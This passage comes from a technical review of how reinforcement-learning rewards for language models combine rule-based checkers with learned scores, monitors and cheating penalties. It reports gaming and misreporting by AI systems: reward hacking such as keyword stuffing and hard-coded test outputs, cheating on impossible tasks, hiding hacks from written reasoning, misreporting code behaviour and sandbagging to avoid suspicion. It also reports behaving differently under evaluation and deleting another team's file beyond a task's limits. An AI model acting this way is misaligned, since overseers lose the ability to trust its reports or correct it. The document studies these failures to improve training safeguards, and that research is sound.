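where *f* is 1 if the answer follows the required format, *v* is 1 if the program passes every test, and *t* is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. A program that fails gets nothing for its reasoning, however good it looks. If every program fails, the reasoning score has no effect and the policy learns nothing beyond the format. If every program passes, the reasoning score alone separates the answers.

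To train the reward model for reasoning, Fan and colleagues had a language model write a line of reasoning, an improved version and a damaged one. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. On a set of coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.4 when trained with the combined reward and 54.9 when trained with the tests alone.

A later version of the paper, which calls the method ReCode, reports results without the gate. When the reasoning score counted for every program, it rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as the strict gate.

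Ye and colleagues use the learned score to choose which answers to train on, and leave it out of the reward. In their method, PROF, the policy writes more answers than it needs and a process reward model scores their steps. PROF ranks the answers the checker accepted separately from those it rejected, and balances their numbers as evenly as it can. It keeps the accepted answers with the highest average step scores, and either the rejected answers with the lowest averages or a random selection of rejected ones. The remaining answers receive the checker's ordinary reward.

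The table applies the three gates to the example. For Posterior-GRPO, the table converts the learned scores to values between 0 and 1 using the function from the Qwen2.5-Math reward. PROF keeps two of the four answers.

| Answer | VeriGate | Posterior-GRPO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.76 | not used |
| C | −1.00 | −0.99 | not used |
| D | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

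PROF discards both disputed answers and trains only on the undisputed ones. If every answer fails the checker, filtering can't help, because the remaining answers all have the same reward.

| Rule | If every answer fails | If every answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, including HERO | The learned score sets the update | The learned score sets the update |
| VeriGate | The process scores set the update | No update |
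| Posterior-GRPO | No update, if the formats are equally good | The reasoning score sets the update |
| PROF | No update | No update |

PROF raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 49.9 to 51.7 when it filtered both the answers the checker accepted and those it rejected, and to 50.6 when it chose the rejected answers at random. With the Llama model, filtering both kinds lowered the average from 23.6 to 22.7, but choosing the rejected answers at random raised it to 25.4. Ye and colleagues suggest the random choice is safer when the process reward model is weak or poorly matched to the policy's style. PROF generates and scores answers that it then discards, but it still beat GRPO when both used the same amount of compute.

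### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

Suppose the checker accepted B by mistake and B's low learned score was right. VeriGate ignores the score and gives B the same advantage as A. HERO, Posterior-GRPO and the Qwen2.5-Math reward give B a smaller advantage than A, but it is still positive, so training makes B more likely. Among the combinations computed here, only the plain sum makes B less likely. It does so by letting the learned score override the checker everywhere, which also ranks C highest.

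PROF does better than the other gates because it can leave B out. Ye and colleagues give a real example from a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin with a balance scale. The solution starts by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine. The rest of the argument depends on that weighing, but the final answer of two weighings matches the reference.

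Among 2,000 answers from the untrained Qwen model, 26.3% of those with a correct final answer contained flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. When PROF dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct answers, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if it had dropped half at random. The filter is therefore only moderately selective, and about 18% of the answers it kept were still flawed. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct test answers from the PROF policy and 8% of those from the GRPO policy.

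PROF also needs better accepted answers to keep in B's place. If B is the only accepted answer in its group, PROF keeps it and gives it the largest advantage. B also gets the largest advantage under HERO, VeriGate and Posterior-GRPO. On hard problems, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit is often the only answer that passes. Training would make the exploit less likely only if a low learned score could cancel the checker's acceptance, for instance through a minimum quality threshold or a penalty for cheating.

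## Rules that let a learned score overrule the checker

Unlike HERO and the gates, some rules let the learned score change the checker's verdict. The score can raise the reward for answers the checker rejected, to correct false rejections, or lower it for answers the checker accepted, to correct false acceptances. These two changes open the reward to different exploits, and a developer can adopt one without the other.

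### Rescuing rejected answers

Answer matchers accept almost no wrong answers but reject many correct ones, so only their rejections need rechecking. Xu and colleagues built a small model, TinyV, to do this. It takes the question, the reference and the policy's final answer, and returns "True" or "False". They trained it from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 labeled examples, half of them correct. Some were real answers the matcher had rejected, and others were variants a larger model wrote by changing the notation.

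During training, TinyV checks only the answers that the matcher has rejected, which added about 6% to the time per step. A version of TinyV that wrote out an analysis before its verdict performed about the same, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. The table compares policies trained with the matcher alone and with both the matcher and TinyV.

| Starting model | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
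|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but much of this comes from HardVerify-Math, which contains only problems on which the matcher had wrongly rejected an answer. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems with known false rejections, so the gain from training on an ordinary set would probably be smaller. But the matcher graded the other three tests, and training with TinyV does less to reward answers in a form the matcher can parse, so the TinyV-trained policy's scores on those tests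 may be too low.

The comparison doesn't include the rate at which TinyV accepts wrong answers, which determines whether rescuing rejected answers improves the reward. Suppose a matcher accepts no wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its Youden's index is 0.90. A second model that recovers 90% of those rejected correct answers raises the index only if it accepts fewer than 9% of the wrong ones. If the matcher rejects 31.6% of correct answers, as on Tao and colleagues' hard-to-check problems, the limit rises to about 28%. Rescue is therefore most useful where correct answers can take many forms.

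Letting a learned score overturn the checker's rejections is riskier on problems the policy rarely solves. If 3 of 100 rejected answers are correct, a model that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones will accept about 3 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Many of those wrong answers will be the only accepted ones in their groups, so GRPO will give them the largest advantages.

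Rescue also exposes the reward to fake answers. A lone symbol always fails the matcher, so it always reaches the second model. Running the matcher first saves computing time but gives no protection against such answers, and the policy in Huang and colleagues' runs exploited a judge in the same position. Gupta and Joshi cite a search that used judges' output probabilities to find short strings they wrongly accept. These strings pushed false-acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 pairs of judge and data set. That is an upper bound, but more realistic additions to an answer still produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and up to 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

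The answers that the second model rescued are easy to audit. If the matcher accepts almost no wrong answers, nearly every false acceptance will be among them. An audit that uses the same reference answers will miss errors caused by a wrong reference, because TinyV compares answers with that reference too.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

A more cautious option is to recheck only a random sample of rejections, say 10%, and correct the rewards for the estimated error rate. Suppose the matcher accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and a strong judge finds that 10 of 40 sampled rejections are also correct. About 100 of the 400 rejected answers are then correct, so the false-rejection rate is about 100/700, or 14%. Subtracting the false-acceptance rate from each reward and dividing by Youden's index (1 minus the two error rates) gives a reward that is right on average.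 Here, an accepted answer would earn 1.17 instead of 1, and a rejected one would still earn 0.

Standard GRPO would undo this correction because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change of scale, even if each prompt has its own error rate. The correction matters only in variants that skip this division, where it gives more weight to prompts with higher error rates. A single overall error rate would be a poor guide in those variants, because errors cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

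The policy can't earn reward for a particular answer by fooling the judge, since the judge's verdicts affect only the estimate. But a correct answer that the matcher rejected still loses its reward. The sample is probably more useful for deciding whether rescuing rejected answers is worth the risk.

### Marking down accepted answers

Instructions with countable requirements show why a developer might want to mark down an answer that the checker accepted. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained policies on requests with added constraints, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear five times. A program checked each constraint, but nothing checked whether the policy had fulfilled the request. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in at least 972 words and with several required words.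 The policy wrote the required words in bold over and over.

The program was right that the answer met the constraints it checked. It was a false acceptance only because the developer also wanted the problem solved. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a preference model's score *S* to the checker's reward *V*:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

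The threshold α was set to 7, about the preference model's average score. In the four-answer example from the last section, the checker accepted A and B, but B had a low learned score. With α at 0, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76. B still earns more than the rejected answers, but training now makes it slightly less likely. C's high learned score has no effect because the checker rejected it.

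B becomes less likely only because A is in the group. If B were the only accepted answer, the rewards would be 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and B's advantage would be +1.73, the same as without the rule. The rule would discourage a lone exploit only if the deduction exceeded the reward for passing.

The rule can favor the learned score more strongly when there are several constraints. If *V* is the share of constraints met, an answer that meets only one of five but scores above the threshold earns 1.2, while an answer that meets all five but scores below the threshold earns 0.5.

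| Training of the Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model meets constraints, and IFBench uses constraints that weren't in the training data. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language-model judge to compare answers to general requests. The preference model restored most of the lost quality, but the policy kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. Part of the loss on IFBench may come from other differences between the runs, such as the number of answers per prompt (8 with the preference model, 16 in the usual set-up).

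### A threshold for each prompt

A single threshold for all prompts has a theoretical weakness. The Bradley–Terry loss compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a score of 7 could be good for one prompt and poor for another.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each prompt. The team was training a Russian-language model for a company's internal applications, and the checker's reward had again led to empty answers. One prompt asked for an estimate of how many of 250 people have allergies, written so that the first letters of the lines spelled "EXAMPLE". The policy wrote only the seven letters, one per line. Tsymboi and colleagues kept Pyatkin and colleagues' formula but set the threshold, α, to the average score of eight answers to the same prompt from a much larger Qwen model.

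They compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of instructions the model followed on a Russian version of IFEval, under the strict standard.

| Version | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.5% |
| Checker, with a penalty based on length | 79.4% |
| Checker, with a penalty from a judge | 76.4% |
| Threshold from reference answers | 79.1% |
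| Threshold from the starting model's answers | 79.3% |
| Threshold from the larger model's answers | 80.2% |

The larger model's threshold gave the best result, but it beat the length penalty by only 0.8 points. The comparison doesn't include a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show that separate thresholds are better. It also measures only whether answers meet the constraints, and the seven letters would have passed that test too.

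Results from the 32-billion-parameter model are more informative about quality. Training on the combined reward raised its score on the same test from 78.7% to 82.7%. Its score on a general chat benchmark rose from 92.5 to 94.9, while its score on the company's own benchmark fell from 66.0 to 64.3. These results are consistent with the answers remaining useful overall.

A high threshold can also make the learned score irrelevant. If none of the policy's accepted answers beats the larger model's average, they all lose the same 0.5 points, and GRPO gives them the same advantages as it would using the checker alone.

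The new weakness is that the policy can earn the bonus with anything the preference model scores highly. When Tsymboi and colleagues used a reward model's score as the only reward in a separate run for general quality, the policy began adding extra questions and answering them, which made its answers longer. The threshold rule limits this because the bonus is fixed, so scoring further above the threshold adds nothing.

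### A band instead of a threshold

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in released models. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a question with the added constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. Three judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same question without the constraint.

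Their remedy, CALIF, scores answers with the starting model instead of a separate reward model. It measures how likely the starting model would be to write the answer if the constraints were removed from the prompt, leaving only the request. The score is the average log-likelihood per token, the unit of text a model writes in. A list of keywords is an unlikely answer to a question about flower prices, so it scores low.

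For each prompt, the starting model first writes one answer with the constraints and one without. Their scores set the lower and upper ends of a band. An answer that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its score falls inside the band, and the ordinary checker's reward if it falls below. An answer that scores above the band earns nothing, even if it meets every constraint. The upper limit avoids rewarding text that is likely only because it is repetitive. The table shows how much this limit matters for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

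| Reward | Constraint score on IFBench | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Checker alone | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Checker and a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

In the third row, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive. This bonus couldn't exceed 0.1 either, so a small learned term can still redirect training if the policy can keep raising it.

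A stronger KL penalty could also protect quality, but the setting that restored quality to 3.98 had a constraint score of only 23.0. Across five model settings, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6 and quality from 4.51 to 4.59. The checker alone raised the constraint score to 44.9 and lowered quality to 2.96.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a judge with a threshold. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu model reached a quality of 5.43 and a constraint score of 26.9, compared with 5.23 and 29.8 for CALIF. The judge used the same instructions as the final quality rating, so the quality comparison favors the judge. CALIF needs no judge, but it assumes the starting model already answers the plain request well. An answer better than the starting model's could fall outside the band and lose its bonus or its whole reward.

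### Requiring both signals

A stricter rule rewards an answer only if both signals approve it. This rejects wrong answers that either signal catches, but also correct answers that either signal mistakenly rejects. On Tao and colleagues' problems, the matcher accepted no wrong answers, so a second requirement could only add false rejections. If the two signals' errors were independent, also requiring AceMath-7B-RM to accept the answer at its lower cut-off would reduce the share of correct answers accepted from 68.4% to 62.7%.

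The rule makes more sense for code, where tests accept some wrong programs, but only with an accurate reward model. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, which gives it a Youden's index of 0.90. Because RM-Mistral-7B rejects nearly a quarter of correct programs, also requiring its approval would lower the index to 0.71, again assuming independent errors. Requiring approval from a model that accepted 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones would instead raise the index to 0.93.

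Some developers may prefer to use the lower of two graded scores. The policy then gains nothing by raising the learned score above the other one. It can still exploit the rule with an answer that scores too high on both, but such an answer is harder to find unless the two signals share weaknesses, as the judges in Zhou's experiment did.

### Penalizing suspected cheating

A monitor is a program or language model that checks answers for particular kinds of cheating, such as code written to recognize the tests. When it flags an answer that passed, the developer can cancel the reward, make it negative, or drop the answer from training. If two of four answers pass and one of them is a flagged cheat, canceling its reward changes its advantage from +1 to −0.58. If the cheat is the only answer that passed, canceling its reward leaves four equal rewards and no update, so only a negative reward discourages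 it. A reward of −1 would give it an advantage of −1.73.

False alarms cause correct answers to be rejected, and they matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems honestly and cheats on 2%, and the monitor flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest solutions. Then more than a third of the flagged answers will be honest.

The main objection is that the policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If a policy writes obvious cheats ten times as often as hidden ones, the obvious ones initially earn most of the undeserved reward. Once the monitor penalizes those, only the hidden cheats still earn it. Random misses are less dangerous, because the policy can't learn to produce them. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, a flaw that worked only half the time did almost no harm.

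Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a broader version of the objection in his talk *Gradient Routing*. He argues that penalizing a model for showing a capability on certain data may train it to hide the capability there while keeping it. He proposes letting the model learn the behavior but controlling which part of the network learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), including Turner, introduced this method, called gradient routing. Training uses a gradient to determine how to change each parameter. Gradient routing sets parts of the gradient to zero for chosen examples, so that those examples change only a chosen part of the network.

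*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to cheating with a method called GRAFT. GRAFT confines what the policy learns from flagged answers to an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and removes the adapter after training. Flagged cheats still earn reward during training, so the policy is under little pressure to learn to hide them.

The experiments included cheats that the monitor could detect and others it couldn't. Without intervention, the policies learned both kinds. Penalizing or dropping flagged answers nearly eliminated the detectable cheats, but the undetectable ones remained common. With GRAFT, policies cheated with trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts while the adapter was in place. Removing the adapter brought cheating of all types close to zero, and the policies still did better on the intended tasks than before training.

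This is good evidence that a monitor doesn't have to recognize every cheat, as long as the hidden cheats depend on much the same parameters as the flagged ones. A policy could still learn an unrelated cheat outside the adapter, where removing the adapter wouldn't affect it. If the monitor flags honest answers by mistake, removing the adapter may also remove useful skills the policy learned from them. GRAFT still uses some penalties, in training steps called anchor updates that lower the reward of flagged answers.

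### Choosing the signal by task

A developer can also avoid many disagreements by deciding in advance which signal to use for each kind of task. Tsymboi and colleagues did this when they evaluated models on their company's requests. A language model first sorted each request by type. For classification and information extraction, a judge then compared the answer with a reference. For summaries and other open-ended writing, the judge compared two answers using a checklist. Agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), rose from 0.62 with a single method to 0.85. Part of that rise may come from the change of question, since it is easier to decide whether an answer matches a reference than which of two answers is better.

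They also trained a separate copy of the model on each signal: one on a reward model's scores, one on the instruction checks with the quality threshold, and one on exact matches for calls to software tools. They then merged the parameters of the three copies. A single model trained on all three rewards from the same starting point scored 60.9 on Russian tool calls, compared with 66.0 for the merged model, and was also worse at following instructions. Another joint run, which started from the copy trained for general quality, came close to the merged model but needed 1.7 times as much training.

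Routing prevents a signal from grading tasks it can't judge, but it doesn't correct the chosen signal's errors. For example, the exact-match reward taught the policy to call a tool whenever it was unsure, and Tsymboi and colleagues corrected this by adding examples in which no tool was suitable. The sorting step also makes mistakes. On the four task types they checked, it agreed with people on 90.6% to 99.6% of requests. It should read only the request, because if it also read the policy's answer, the policy could learn to write answers that send it to the more lenient signal.

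## What developers report about their own training

Large developers also use each signal for different kinds of tasks. Their technical reports and system cards (public documents on a new model's behavior and safety tests) describe this split and some of what went wrong. These reports are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because developers rarely train a large model twice with only the reward changed. A strong final model shows that its rewards were good enough, but other rewards might have worked as well.

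### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model whose first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned mathematics, coding and logic without a reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward was the equally weighted sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between specified tags. The developers had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, so they used neither models that score whole answers nor models that score individual steps.

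If correctness and format are each worth one point, a correct answer without the format tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them. But once every answer in a group has the tags, the format point cancels out under GRPO and only correctness affects the updates. A learned score used in place of the format reward would keep affecting them.

This was a change for DeepSeek, which had preferred a reward model to raw test results when it trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2 the year before. Both choices may have been right, because a reward model can compensate for tests that cover too little in a short run, while a longer run gives the policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

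The final DeepSeek-R1 was trained partly with preference scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the training stages. The model first learned from examples of long reasoning, then from rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. A last phase of reinforcement learning kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added preference models for helpfulness and safety. No program can check whether advice is helpful, so prompts asking for advice would have had no reward without a learned score.

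According to the survey, preference rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. This is plausible, but testing it would take a second run that introduced the preference rewards earlier. Even when each prompt gets only one signal, the signals can interfere with each other because all the prompts train the same parameters. Tsymboi and colleagues saw such interference when their jointly trained model did worse on tool calls than the merged one.

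### How Step 3.5 Flash divides the work

A year later, StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) described a finer division for a model with 196 billion parameters.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code, instructions with constraints | Rule-based checker |
| Science and technical questions | Model that checks the answer |
| Open-ended requests | Preference model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer |
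| Web searches | Language model that scores whether the answer names the right entities |
| Research reports | Judge with a rubric |

StepFun compared a learned signal with a rule only for the second row. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, a model-based checker beat the standard answer matcher by 2.0% on average. Huang and colleagues gained a similar 2.3 points by adding an untrained judge. Both gains probably came from rejecting fewer correct answers. But 450 steps may be too few to show whether the model learns to exploit the checker. The scores from Huang and colleagues' trained judge began to diverge from true accuracy at about that point, and StepFun's comparison of training algorithms ran for about 5,000 steps.

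On open-ended requests, the preference model estimates how likely the policy's answer is to beat the reference answer, with a deduction for length. StepFun overrides this score with a 0 if the answer contains invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages. This works like a gate for tasks that have no overall checker. Even without a way to test whether an answer is good, a developer can test for a few faults that make it unacceptable.

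StepFun trained the preference model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choices that matched human preference labels. Like matching final answers, this method also rewards correct choices made for bad reasons. StepFun therefore trained another model to detect flawed reasoning behind correct choices and reduce the reward for those choices. In a 200-step comparison, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

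StepFun also replaces one kind of rejection with a learned estimate. When a policy reaches its length limit before finishing, the checker has no answer to accept, and the reward is usually 0. StepFun argues that this treats unfinished work as wrong. It instead uses a second network's prediction of the final reward, and reports that training stayed stable even when a fifth of the answers were cut off. But if a cut-off attempt earns, for example, 0.3 and a finished wrong answer earns 0, training could favor reaching the limit on hard problems.

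Before the final round of reinforcement learning, StepFun trained separate expert models for different domains and had a single model learn from their answers, after filtering out those that mixed languages or reasoned for too long. Some style preferences therefore entered through the choice of training examples, which gave the model no score to maximize.

The finished model scored 85.4% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, about the same as much larger systems. The division of rewards didn't prevent a strong result, but the network design, training data and algorithm also contributed. The short comparisons are better evidence about the rewards because StepFun changed one part at a time.

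### Cheating rates in system cards

System cards report how often a finished model cheats on tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, reproduces figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the models now on the market. Anthropic gave the model tasks with no honest solution, so any apparent success had to be cheating.

| Task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
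|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | None against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Don't cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | None against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Don't cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These rates are much higher than one would expect on ordinary work, where a capable model can usually succeed honestly. They still matter for training, because reinforcement learning also includes problems the policy can't yet solve honestly.

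The second and fourth rows show that Mythos Preview cheated less when told not to. It could therefore often tell that a shortcut was unwanted, but took it anyway when nobody had ruled it out. The same instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 worse on the screen tasks.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a comparison on more realistic work, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. The card says such tests are limited because a model may recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it.

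Outside testers have found cheating in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and recorded the highest cheating rate of any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

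### The December 2026 comparison

In early December 2026, several news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than competing models. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on December 1. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Some rates in the table come directly from the tracker, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which took them from the tracker.

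| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates, but both Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the improvement isn't confined to two companies. Small differences among the lowest rates mean little, because a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would have a rate of 0.8%.

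Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than wrong answers that pass a test. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A checker that measured only free space would have accepted the deletion.

The low rates are encouraging, but they don't show which training change produced them. Better tests, penalties from a monitor and examples of honest work could each have lowered the rates. Developers can't train on Gray Swan's scenarios because they are private, but a model could still notice that it is being tested.

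In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took only a couple of days and the main result concerns a single task, so peralice calls it tentative.

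The same post describes flagged runs that at first looked like the grader's mistakes. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solutions used, which hid what the code did. A judge that read only the model's description of its program would have missed this.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A penalty for cheating can make cheating harder to see, as Google's experience shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and played no part in any released model.

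| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first row alone would suggest that the penalty worked. But if the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features in the second row did, then hacks the model did not discuss openly roughly quadrupled, while those it did discuss fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in wording would then mean that the model wrote less about its hacks or described them in other terms. These figures are approximate because the features are only a rough guide to the number of hacks.

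Unlike most accounts from developers, this one includes a comparison. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking, although the result comes from one pair of runs. The effect may also vary between developers, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

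The result supports the objection that penalizing visible cheats still leaves hidden ones rewarded. GRAFT mostly avoids this pressure toward hidden cheating. The result is also relevant to rules that reward good reasoning, such as Posterior-GRPO. If the reasoning score drops whenever the reasoning reveals a shortcut, a policy can get a higher reward by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. A developer who wants to use the reasoning to catch cheats should therefore keep the reasoning score out of the reward.

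### Policies that learn what the grader wants

Besides finding a grader's errors by chance, a capable model can work out what the grader checks and aim for that. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training. The model found that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned, so it chose to report success at once whenever the input was empty.

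Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more common in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model aiming to please the grader and one aiming to do what its developer intends behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

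They took checkpoints, saved copies from different stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain habit, such as using double quotes in code, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy shows the habit and *R*₂ how often the second does, the measure is

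$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents must describe both parties' wishes, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed the others wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known party, and on short coding tasks the method identified the right party each time.

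Across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users or developers. Results changed much less in comparisons without the grader, so later checkpoints learning more from documents doesn't fully explain the trend. Another test had the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
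|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty produced the large change. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, much more than the early checkpoint's did. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. These checkpoints also never went through the safety training that released models receive.

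Other models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

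### What this means for adding a second grader

None of these experiments trained a policy against two graders, so any conclusion about combined rewards is an inference. If a second grader catches the first one's false acceptances, a reward-seeking policy has an incentive to do honest work wherever both graders apply. The late checkpoint's 9% suggests that this incentive can change behavior substantially.

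But the improvement may last only while the policy can tell that the second grader will be used. Suppose a judge reads the programs for half of the coding tasks, and the prompts reveal which half. The policy can get full reward by writing general solutions for that half and hard-coding the test outputs for the rest. Judging a random sample of answers, with no sign in the prompt of which ones, would remove that option. Audits have the same weakness, because a policy that recognizes an audit can satisfy it without changing what it does elsewhere.

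A policy that reasons about its graders may also find their weaknesses sooner. Lyu and colleagues had to teach their policy to write fake answers, but a policy that deduces what a grader rewards could write one on its first attempt. Its past behavior would then poorly predict which flaw it will exploit.

Dividing tasks among many graders, as StepFun does, might have another drawback, which is that it encourages a model to work out what the current grader rewards. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework predicting that more varied training with the same amount of computing favors strategies that work across tasks. This is one such strategy, though nobody has shown that dividing tasks among graders encourages it.

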